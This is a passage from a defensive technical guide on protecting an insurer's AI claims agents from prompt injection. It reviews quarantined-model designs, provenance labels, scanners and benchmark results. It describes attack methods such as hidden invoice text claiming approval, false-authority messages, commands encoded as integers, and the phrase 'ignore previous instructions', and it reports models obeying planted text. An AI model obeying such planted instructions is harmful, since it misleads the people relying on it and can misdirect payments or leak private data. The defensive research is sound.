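It can combine several of these in one message, called a handoff. Lists of values must be short, because a long list of numbers could spell out a sentence. Free text may cross only inside an opaque variable. The model supplier's structured-output feature enforces these rules. The quarantined model can read anything.

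The researchers built three agents this way. In the shopping agent, the quarantined model reads each product review and returns two integers from 0 to 10, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for how relevant the review is. The privileged agent uses the median of each score across reviews, which limits the influence of a single hostile review. In the calendar agent, the quarantined model reads an email thread and returns a list of proposed times, chosen from fixed one-hour slots.

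The bug-fixing agent has the most complex handoff. Its quarantined model reads a bug report, picks one of 52 bug categories, and identifies suspicious code by line numbers and the file's position in a numbered list. A planner that never sees the report then writes three repair plans, and a judge that has the report returns only the number of the best plan.

| Agent | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, defended | Successful attacks, undefended | Successful attacks, defended |
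|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The first two agents showed no measurable loss of usefulness, with differences of only three shopping requests out of 500 and one email thread out of 100. The bug-fixing agent solved 42 fewer of its 180 bugs. Jacob and colleagues attribute this to the importance of ordinary language in real bug reports. The quarantined model can pass on a bug's probable location, but not the reporter's explanation of what should have happened.

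The zeros follow from the design, because the attacker's wording never reached the privileged agent. They confirm that the researchers built the separation correctly for the text they treated as hostile. But the shopping agent reads the rest of the product page directly, including the description, so a dishonest seller could put a command there.

The calendar agent can let an attacker's text reach the privileged agent through stored data, a gap that matters more for a database. It keeps a meeting's description in an opaque variable, but the program then inserts that description into the user's calendar, which the privileged agent can read. If a later session loads the calendar with its descriptions, the attacker's text arrives as part of a trusted source. The tests would not have caught this because they covered one email thread at a time. The insurer therefore has to apply the type rules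 whenever a privileged model reads from the database, as well as when a document first arrives.

### Who may receive which field

For claim 1042, the handoff to the payment program could look like this:

```json
{
  "claim": 1042,
  "treatment_date": "2026-04-03",
  "total_cents": 123450,
  "currency": "EUR",
  "treatment_type": "outpatient",
  "clinic": 318,
  "account": "$ACCOUNT_1042",
  "account_matches_last_payment": "yes",
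  "hidden_text_found": "yes"
}
```

The payment program here consists of a privileged model that prepares payments and the code that carries them out. Code can restrict the date to real dates within a set period, which makes it a choice from a fixed list even though a date isn't one of the four types. Code also compares the account number with the one the insurer last used, so this check doesn't depend on a model that has read the invoice.

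| Field | Payment program | Summarising assistant | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment date | A date in the last two years | The same | Every version, with its evidence link |
| Total | Whole cents, up to 5,000,000 | The same | Every version, with its evidence link |
| Type of treatment | One of 12 choices | The same | The choice and the supporting passage |
| Clinic | Number in the insurer's list | The same | The name as written |
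| Bank account | Opaque variable, and whether it matches the last payment | Whether it matches | The full number |
| Notes | Nothing | Opaque variable | The full text |
| Hidden text | Yes or no | Yes or no | Its position and the page image |
| Psychiatric report | Three yes/no answers | Nothing | Restricted reference |

The auditor is a person and can read the clinic's text without letting it control a program. A model that helps the auditor would read that text directly, so it needs other safeguards.

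The clinic's number works like the file numbers in the bug-fixing agent. The quarantined model matches the name on the invoice to an entry in the insurer's list and passes on only the entry's number. The insurer has to supply the names in that list. If clinics type their own names into a web registration form, an attacker can write one of the supposedly fixed choices, as with the ForcedLeak flaw in Salesforce.

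When the assistant finishes its summary, the controller can show the manager the notes, labelled as text from the clinic. If the program saves the summary, it should save the variable's name in place of the notes, so that the next model to read the summary doesn't receive them.

### How much text a number can hold

A choice among k options carries at most log₂(k) bits of information, and one character of ordinary text takes up eight bits in a computer. This gives a rough test of whether a field has room for a sentence:

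| Field | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no answer | 2 | 1 |
| Type of treatment | 12 | 3.6 |
| Date in the last two years | 730 | 9.5 |
| Total in cents, up to 50,000 EUR | 5,000,000 | 22.3 |
| Any 64-bit integer | 2^64 | 64 |
| 100 integers from 0 to 127 | 128^100 | 700 |

The total can hold fewer than three characters of text. An unrestricted 64-bit integer can hold eight. For example, the eight bytes of 8097886785187575585 spell "pay now!" in ASCII. A list of numbers is worse because it can use one small number for each letter. The numbers 112, 97, 121 spell "pay", and a hundred such numbers can spell a full sentence.

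Jacob and colleagues write that an integer can't represent a command. That is too strong for integers without a range, because a 19-digit number can encode a short piece of text, although a model seems unlikely to decode it unless asked. The insurer loses nothing by setting a range, since no honest invoice totals 8 quintillion cents. Decimals also need a fixed number of places, because a valid decimal such as 1234.50112097121 can end in the ASCII codes for "pay" (112, 097, 121). Storing the total in whole cents avoids this problem.

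The limit on lists has to cover everything the model receives at once. If the assistant summarises 500 invoices from one clinic, it gets 500 totals that the clinic chose. Code can add up the totals first and pass on only the sum.

An international bank account number can have up to 34 letters and digits, which is long enough to hold a short command, so the system passes it on only as an opaque variable.

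### Wrong values of the right type

A field too small to hold a sentence can still cause a large loss. If text in the invoice causes the quarantined model to return 923450 cents instead of 123450, the result is still a valid integer within the permitted range. Jacob and colleagues exclude false and misleading inputs from their threat model because such inputs don't change the model's task, though they acknowledge that an attacker could still use them to mislead the privileged agent. Their guarantee therefore doesn't cover data injection, the most common kind of attack in the hireEZ CVs.

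Dongol (2026), in *Relativising Integrity and Robustness*, draws a precise line between the attacks that such a design should stop and those it may allow. The example is an agent with orders to pay the invoice in Bob's latest email. Dongol compares it with a reference agent that follows the same plan and never obeys text in a document. An action is acceptable if some invoice could have made the reference agent take it too:

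| Planted text | Could an invoice make the reference agent do this? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Change the payee to Mallory | Yes, by naming Mallory as payee | Accepted |
| Also pay Mallory £1,000 | No, the plan has one payment | Rejected |
| Delete Bob's email afterwards | No, the plan has no deletions | Rejected |

This definition of what prompt injection adds is sensible, but an insurer that pays Mallory loses the money either way. Payment limits, a comparison with the last account, and a clerk's approval for changes have to deal with the first case.

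The schema also shouldn't let the quarantined model fill in any field that the sender has no right to decide. If the schema had a yes/no field called "approved", the white line on page 2 could set it to "yes", and that alone would release 1,234.50 EUR. Approval should come only from the insurer's own records. Dongol models a support desk with a similar weakness, in which planted text makes the model accept any customer's credentials.

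Typed fields also lose legitimate information. "The second treatment was cancelled, and a corrected invoice will follow" fits none of the fields for claim 1042. Neither does a new patient's name, an address or the description of an injury. Code can pass such text along in opaque variables, and a list of choices can include "other, needs a person". But a privileged model can't reason about the wording, so a task that depends on the wording needs either a clerk or a model that can't take actions.

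### A machine-checked analysis

An attacker may still obtain secrets even if no commands reach the privileged model. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, November 2026) tests this with mathematical proofs about 25 small example agents. Dongol produced the proofs with help from Claude Code, and the proof checker Isabelle/HOL verified every step.

The analysis again uses a reference agent that never obeys untrusted text. For two runs r₁ and r₂ with different secrets, a leak means that the attacker sends the same content but sees different messages:

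Act(r₁) = Act(r₂) and Obs(r₁) ≠ Obs(r₂)

An agent is relatively secure if the reference agent could also have revealed the difference between those secrets, possibly in reply to different content from the attacker. So an agent whose job is to send its user's calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting is relatively secure, even if a planted command makes it send the calendar.

Three of the examples use the dual-model pattern:

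| Agent | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Untagged | A quarantined model drafts a reply from the user's private notes and the attacker's email | Leaks, because the reply can quote the notes |
| Tagged | The same, but code refuses to send anything derived from the notes | Secure, but the code refuses the honest reply too |
| Tagged, with a branch | The quarantined model's answer decides whether the agent sends 1 or 0 | Leaks one fact about the notes |

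The insurer could realistically make the mistake of using the untagged agent. If a quarantined model reads the clinic's email and the psychiatric report together to draft a reply, it could put the diagnosis in the draft. Opaque variables would help the attacker here, because the privileged model would send the draft without reading it.

The tagged agent is secure no matter how the quarantined model behaves, as long as the attacker can't see the contents of refused messages. But the tag is crude, because the code treats every answer as private if any of its inputs was private. In this example that blocks every reply, so an insurer would need a person to release the harmless ones.

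The branching agent shows how typed fields can leak information. Both 1 and 0 are public constants, so each message passes the tag check, but the choice between them reveals something about the notes. If a yes/no field in claim 1042 depended on both documents, a planted sentence in the email could make the answer depend on the diagnosis, and the clinic could learn one bit from which standard letter it received. Repeated emails could extract more. CaMeL has a strict mode that also tags such choices, but Dongol did not model it. Giving each quarantined model only one document avoids this leak, as long as no later step combines the models' answers in a letter to an outsider.

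The analysis also supports using typed fields. Dongol proves that if no untrusted value can act as an instruction, the agent behaves exactly like the reference agent under any plan, and gives a typed interface as one way to meet that condition. The proof doesn't show that a real model never treats a number as a command, so the ranges still matter.

### Twin Agent and short hints

Because of the loss in bug fixing, some of the same researchers tried passing on a little text. *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) uses an Explore Agent that reads untrusted content and a Safe Agent that acts. The Explore Agent sees what the Safe Agent has done and sends it a hint of at most 100 or 200 characters about the next step. Because both agents have this history, the hint only has to supply what is missing. A detector checks each hint for prompt injection, and the program shortens or blocks hints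 that are too long.

Their security argument is that attacks on the strongest current models tend to need long passages. The results on ordinary, fixed attacks were good:

| Tasks and model | Design | Tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixing, GPT-5.2 | Undefended | 61.2% | 97.0% |
| | Nothing crosses | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| | Twin Agent | 62.5% | 0.0% |
| Office, travel and banking tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Undefended | 61.9% | 41.5% |
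| | CaMeL | 30.9% | 0.0% |
| | Twin Agent | 62.9% | 0.1% |

The comparison is slightly unfair to CaMeL because the researchers allowed it three attempts instead of ten. Its developers had reported about 35%. Twin Agent also dropped from 90.5% to 66.7% on tasks in the messaging program Slack, which its average doesn't show. At hint lengths of 50 and 100 characters, Twin Agent cost about twice as much to run as the undefended bug-fixing agent.

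Hu and colleagues then attacked their own design. They used a model to search for effective short messages and planted an instruction in the bug report telling the Explore Agent to copy one into its hint. In a separate test, the Explore Agent obeyed every time. Hostile hints got past the detector in 57 of 232 full runs, and the Safe Agent carried out the attack in 11 of those 57, or 4.7% of all runs. None of the 11 attacks worked again when repeated five times, so success was partly luck. An insurer would still be at risk, because a criminal can keep sending invoices until one works. The researchers offer no formal guarantee. They also found that longer hints made the agent more useful but easier to attack.

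Twin Agent is a reasonable choice for open-ended work such as bug fixing, where nobody can list the useful facts in advance, but it suits claim 1042 badly. The white line on page 2 is 69 characters long, so it fits inside a hint. It also contains a false statement instead of a command, whereas the adaptive attacks tried to make the agent write or delete a file. The payment program needs only a few values that the insurer can list in advance, and typed fields can carry those without any of the clinic's wording.

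## Letting a model read stored text as evidence

Some questions about claim 1042 depend on a document's exact wording. Suppose the patient emails a two-page complaint about the rejection. A manager wants a summary, a clerk wants to check a sentence the patient quotes from the insurer's letter, and an auditor asks why the insurer first refused to pay. Typed fields leave out the wording, so a model has to read the stored text.

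The insurer can still limit the harm, most effectively with measures that work even if the model follows a planted instruction. Weaker measures only make the model less likely to follow it.

### Taking away the power to act

The model that reads the complaint should be quarantined, with no tools for making payments, sending emails or searching other claims. Ordinary code should show the model's answer as plain text without images or links, because the EchoLeak attack used the answer to send data out of the company. The model should also receive only the documents the question requires, so that a planted sentence can't make it reveal a diagnosis from a psychiatric report it never received.

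The summary can still be wrong, and a manager may act on it. A person should therefore have to approve payments, bank account changes and letters to patients. The approval screen should take the amount, the account and the claim's status from the database and show the relevant passage from the original. If the clerk sees only the model's summary, a sentence that made the summary wrong will probably mislead the clerk.

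### Loading only the cited passage

If the auditor asks about the treatment date, the program can follow the evidence link and load only the line with "03/04/2026" and its label, so the white line on page 2 never reaches the model. But the model might then miss context, such as a sentence two paragraphs further down that cancels the treatment. To provide more context, the program could load the surrounding paragraph and let the model request a neighbouring one by number. If the auditor asks for a summary of the complaint, the model has to read the whole complaint.

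*LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models follow instructions planted in long documents. Models reviewed research papers, screened CVs, reviewed code and summarised email threads, with 100 generated documents for each task, many of them thousands of tokens long. The most effective handwritten attack was a message made to look as if it came from someone in authority, such as a conference's organisers. On the email threads, GPT-4.1 followed this message in 68% of cases, compared with 2% for a planted "ignore previous instructions" message.

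The researchers also moved the false authority's message around. With the small model Llama 3.1 8B, it succeeded this often:

| Task | Near the front | In the middle | Near the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code review | 53% | 85% | 87% |
| Email summary | 62% | 71% | 70% |
| Paper review | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| CV screening | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The difference for code review is large, but the one for emails could be due to chance. Liu and colleagues don't know why later text had more influence. Attackers can choose where to put their text, so the insurer should test its assistant with planted sentences near the end of a document, where the white line is.

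The length of the text mattered most for models with a defence. MetaSecAlign 8B is a version of the same Llama model that its developers trained to ignore instructions in data. No attack succeeded when it received only a paper's abstract, but 2% did with two more sections and 78% with the full paper. The 78% seems to be an average over all four tasks, because the paper-review result elsewhere in the study is 100%. Without a defence, attacks succeeded 92% of the time even when the model had only the abstract. A short passage therefore helps mainly by leaving out the planted sentence, since an unprotected model will probably still follow the sentence if it is there.

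### How a source label gets lost

Each passage in a prompt should have a source label, such as "clinic, invoice o2, page 2" or "clerk 17, correction". Code can take these labels from the provenance log. They help the model write "according to the clinic's invoice, the claim is approved" instead of "the claim is approved". Code can also use them to enforce rules, for example that text from outside the insurer never justifies a payment.

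The label disappears easily when a model rewrites the text. For example, a saved summary of the notes on claim 1042 lists the insurer's assistant as its author, even if it repeats the white line. Hashes and signatures don't reveal the problem, because the assistant did write the summary.

In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured this loss in AI agents that save notes for later. They built 350 pairs of conversation histories. In one history of each pair, the user stated a fact or a wish, while in the other the same claim came from a source with no right to decide the matter, such as a third party's report. Seven models then each saved notes under seven sets of instructions.

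In 48 of the 49, at least one note gave a claim more authority than its source had. The other avoided the error only because it saved none of the unauthorised claims. On average, the models left out 74.0% of these claims, saved 8.2% with their limits intact and saved 17.8% without them. When the models saved an unauthorised claim, they dropped its limits about two-thirds of the time. Under neutral instructions that also required the models to keep the claim, the share saved without limits rose to 55.8%. It fell to 9.9% when the instructions also told them to preserve the speaker and any uncertainty.

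The researchers then gave each claim to a model that could act on it:

| What the model received | Unauthorised actions | Authorised tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| The claim, with its source described in words | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| The claim and a correct authority label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| The claim, its source in words and a correct label | 2.7% | 53.9% |
| The claim and the lowest label in the whole conversation | 5.1% | 5.1% |

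Describing the source in the note's wording helped only a little. A separate label with a fixed definition of what the claim may authorise helped far more. Labelling too broadly, as in the last row, blocked nearly all the legitimate work along with the unauthorised actions.

In a complete system, a model picked the message that best supported each note, and code derived the label from that message's role. Unauthorised actions fell from 59 in 350 cases to none, and the number of completed tasks hardly changed. Only 139 of the unauthorised claims remained in the notes, so the true failure rate for those claims could still be about 2%. This design suits the insurer well because the model never chooses a trust level itself.

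### The lowest trust of any source

The safe rule is that a derived text inherits the lowest trust of the texts it came from:

trust(summary) = min(trust(s₁), trust(s₂), ..., trust(sₙ))

Suppose the insurer has just two levels, internal and outside:

| Text | Sources | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection of 14 April | Payment system | Internal |
| Correction of 2 September | Clerk 17 | Internal |
| Notes field | Clinic's invoice | Outside |
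| Summary A | All three | Outside |
| Summary B | The rejection and the correction | Internal |

Summary A remains an outside text however many times a model rewrites it. A manager can read it, but no program may treat its statement about an approval as a decision by the insurer. A person can raise its trust level by checking it against the sources, and the log should record that as a new event. Summary B is labeled "internal" because of who supplied its facts, so it may still contain mistakes the model made when repeating them.

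If every prompt includes an outside document, every summary counts as outside text, which is the problem in the last row of the test by Zhan and colleagues. The insurer can avoid this by having the model summarise internal and outside texts in separate calls. Programs that need the claim's status should read it from its own field, not from a summary.

### MemLineage

Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *MemLineage*, built this kind of inheritance into the memory of AI agents. Their program signs every entry, adds it to a Merkle log, and links it to the older entries that were in the model's input when it wrote the new one. Each link has a weight w between 0 and 1 for how much the older entry influenced the new one. The trust scale runs the other way from the one above, from 0 for trusted text to 3 for text from outside. A new entry c takes the worst value among its parents p whose weight is above a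 threshold τ:

trust(c) = max over p of (1[w(p,c) > τ] × trust(p))

The square bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The weights can come from a second model's estimate or from measurements inside an open-weight model. The simplest method gives every text in the prompt a weight of 1, and it is the best choice for an insurer whose own code assembles the prompts.

When weights are estimated, a text can lose its label after repeated rewriting. In one test schedule, the weight started at 0.9 and fell by 30% with each rewriting, giving 0.9, 0.63, 0.44, 0.31 and 0.22. With a threshold of 0.3, the outside label lasts through four rewritings. The fifth text has no parent above the threshold, so MemLineage treats it as fully trusted. Ouyang and Hou call this default conservative, but for a payment system it is permissive. They mention that an organisation can switch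 the default to untrusted, though this causes more false alarms.

When an agent retrieves an entry, the program checks the signature and puts the trust level beside the text. Before a sensitive action, a gate checks which entries the action's details came from. It can allow the action, refuse it, ask a person, remove the untrusted passage and let the model try again, or replace the untrusted detail with one from a trusted source. For claim 1042, the last option would replace the new account number on the invoice with the number on file. That would stop a criminal, but it would pay the old account if the clinic really had changed banks, so asking a clerk is better.

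In tests with a scripted agent, signatures alone stopped one of three types of attack, and MemLineage stopped all three. On six banking tasks deliberately made vulnerable, successful attacks fell from six to none. These small tests show that the mechanism does what its rules specify, but the scripted attackers didn't adapt to the defence. The gate also controls only actions, so it wouldn't stop the assistant from telling a manager that claim 1042 was approved.

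### Marking text as data

The next measure is to show the model which part of its input is a document and which part is its task. There are four common ways:

| Method | What happens to the clinic's text | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Delimiters | Code puts a marker before and after it | The text may contain a copy of the marker |
| Encoding | Code changes its form, for example by putting ^ in place of each space | A model that can read the text can still follow it |
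| Message roles | Code puts it in a type of message with less authority | Models don't always respect the ranking |
| Training | Developers train the model to rank instructions by source | The habit can fail on unfamiliar inputs |

Using a random marker for each call can make delimiters harder to copy. But in *LongPIBench*, delimiters only reduced the average attack success rate from 98% to 96%, and repeating the task after the document did no better.

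OpenAI's published rules rank the developer's system message above the user's message and give tool results "no authority" of their own. A programmer could therefore present the clinic's text as a fake tool result, so that the model would rank it lowest. Gros and Gleave (2026) expected this to help and tested it on seven models in *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs*.

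The models graded answers to maths problems, scored chatbot replies and chose the better of two replies. Three other models wrote the attacks, which were texts meant to win a good grade without containing an answer. Each attacking model had seven rounds to improve its text, and the researchers then tried the best texts on 60 new items. Including a mock tool result in the prompt made attacks more successful in 29 of 60 comparisons and less successful in one. The other 30 were inconclusive.

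The effect was clearest in the grading of maths answers. These are the average success rates of the attacks on four of the models:

| Model | Everything in one user message | Mock tool result | No tool, with a warning | Mock tool result, with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 28% | 60% | 2% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58% | 91% | 36% | 28% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43% | 91% | 52% | 85% |
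| Gemma 4 26B | 48% | 53% | 34% | 15% |

The warning told the model that the answer was untrusted and might try to influence the grade. For GPT-5.4, the warning worked very well without the tool result but not at all when the tool result was included. Across all tasks and models, warnings clearly helped in 7 of 42 comparisons and clearly hurt in 3.

Gros and Gleave suggest that models trust tool results because the ones they see in training, such as calculations and web searches, are usually correct. A text's role marks both where it came from and how much authority it has, and these can conflict. Style seems to matter more than role. In experiments Gros and Gleave cite, models still internally represented text in a user's style largely as a user's message after researchers had labelled it as a tool result.

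The successful attacks typically repeated the verdict the attacker wanted and claimed that someone had already verified it. The white line in claim 1042, which states that the claim is approved, does almost the same. Most of the models ran without extended reasoning. When the researchers replayed attacks on GPT-5.4-mini with reasoning switched on, the success rate with a mock tool result fell from 97% to 27%, although nobody had adapted the attacks to the new setting. The insurer should still mark documents, since this takes almost no effort, but it has to test the exact format with the exact model.

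### Scanning the text

A scanner examines a text before the model reads it. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) describes three common types: scanners that look for known phrases, scanners that use a model trained on examples of attacks, and scanners that measure similarity to past attacks. Munirathinam's phrase-based scanner caught about 92% of attacks that openly told a model to ignore its instructions, but only 35% to 45% of subtler ones hidden in documents. Attackers who know which filter or marker they face and adapt to it usually get past it.

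Long texts make scanning harder. *LongPIBench* tested nine scanners, and these are the results for five of them on generated email threads:

| Scanner | Harmless threads flagged | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard | 1% | 98% |
| PIShield | 0% | 85% |
| Attention Tracker | 43% | 21% |
| DataSentinel | 77% | 14% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 95% | 0% |

The other four flagged either everything or nothing. Scanning the threads in smaller pieces missed fewer attacks but raised more false alarms. Results on short texts can look much better. VentureBeat reports that Prompt Guard 2 and a second program that audits an agent's reasoning cut successful attacks on a public set of agent tasks from 17.6% to 1.75%. But an insurer that used Prompt Guard 2 on long complaints might have to send nearly every one to a clerk. A scanner is more useful for choosing which documents to check first than for deciding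 which ones are safe.

### Current models

Developers' own tests suggest that recent models resist planted instructions much better than older ones. The Decoder reports that 2.0% of attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in a test by the security company Gray Swan that allowed 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. In 129 browser scenarios with Anthropic's own safeguards, no attack succeeded. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt injection test it covers, but says the model is more likely than earlier ones to follow some malicious instructions. For GPT-5.6, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives rates of 2.94% to 3.77%, depending on the version, for instructions hidden in material that an agent reads.

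GPT-5.6 did far worse in *LongPIBench*. The false message from an authority succeeded in 61% of cases, while the model gave the attacker's preferred answer in only 8% without an attack. The results probably differ so much because the two tests measured different failures. OpenAI tested agents that read malicious instructions through tools, while *LongPIBench* mostly measured whether a false message changed a judgement or a summary. Summarising a complaint is closer to what *LongPIBench* tested. Reco, a security company, also found that Anthropic's Fable 5 followed an instruction in a customer record despite being told to treat such records as passive data.

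### Cleaning on storage or on reading

A program can also remove suspicious passages. PromptLocate, the best defence on average in *LongPIBench*, finds the planted passage and deletes it before the model reads the rest. It stopped every attack in three older benchmarks with short texts, but 45% still succeeded in the long documents. The insurer has to decide when to do this cleaning:

| | Before storage | On each reading |
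|---|---|---|
| Cost | Once per document | Every time a model reads it |
| A program that skips the cleaning | Still gets the cleaned text | Gets the planted sentence |
| A better filter next year | Doesn't change the stored text unless someone reruns it | Applies to old documents at once |
| A false alarm | Removes the passage for every reader | Affects only that reading |

If the insurer cleans its only copy of the clinic's invoice, it can no longer prove that the invoice contained a hidden sentence, find other invoices with the same wording, or restore a genuine sentence that the filter removed by mistake. MemLineage avoids this by keeping deleted entries in the log and adding a marker for each deletion.

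The insurer can combine the advantages by keeping the original and the full extracted text unchanged and storing a filtered copy as a further layer. Models get the filtered copy by default, and only authorised auditors and repair jobs can open the full text. For claim 1042, this is the copy t2, which the insurer made when it compared page 2 with its image:

```json
{
  "id": "t2", "from": "t1", "original": "o2",
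  "filter": "visible text 1.4", "trust": "outside",
  "removed": [
    {"page": 2, "start": 1180, "end": 1249, "reason": "not visible"}
  ]
}
```

The copy keeps its "outside" label because a filter can miss things. A neutral placeholder should mark the gap, so a reader knows something is missing and can ask a clerk to look at the original. The positions also let code translate an evidence link from the filtered copy back to the full text. When the insurer installs a better filter, it makes a new copy from t1 and looks for summaries that a model wrote from the old copy.
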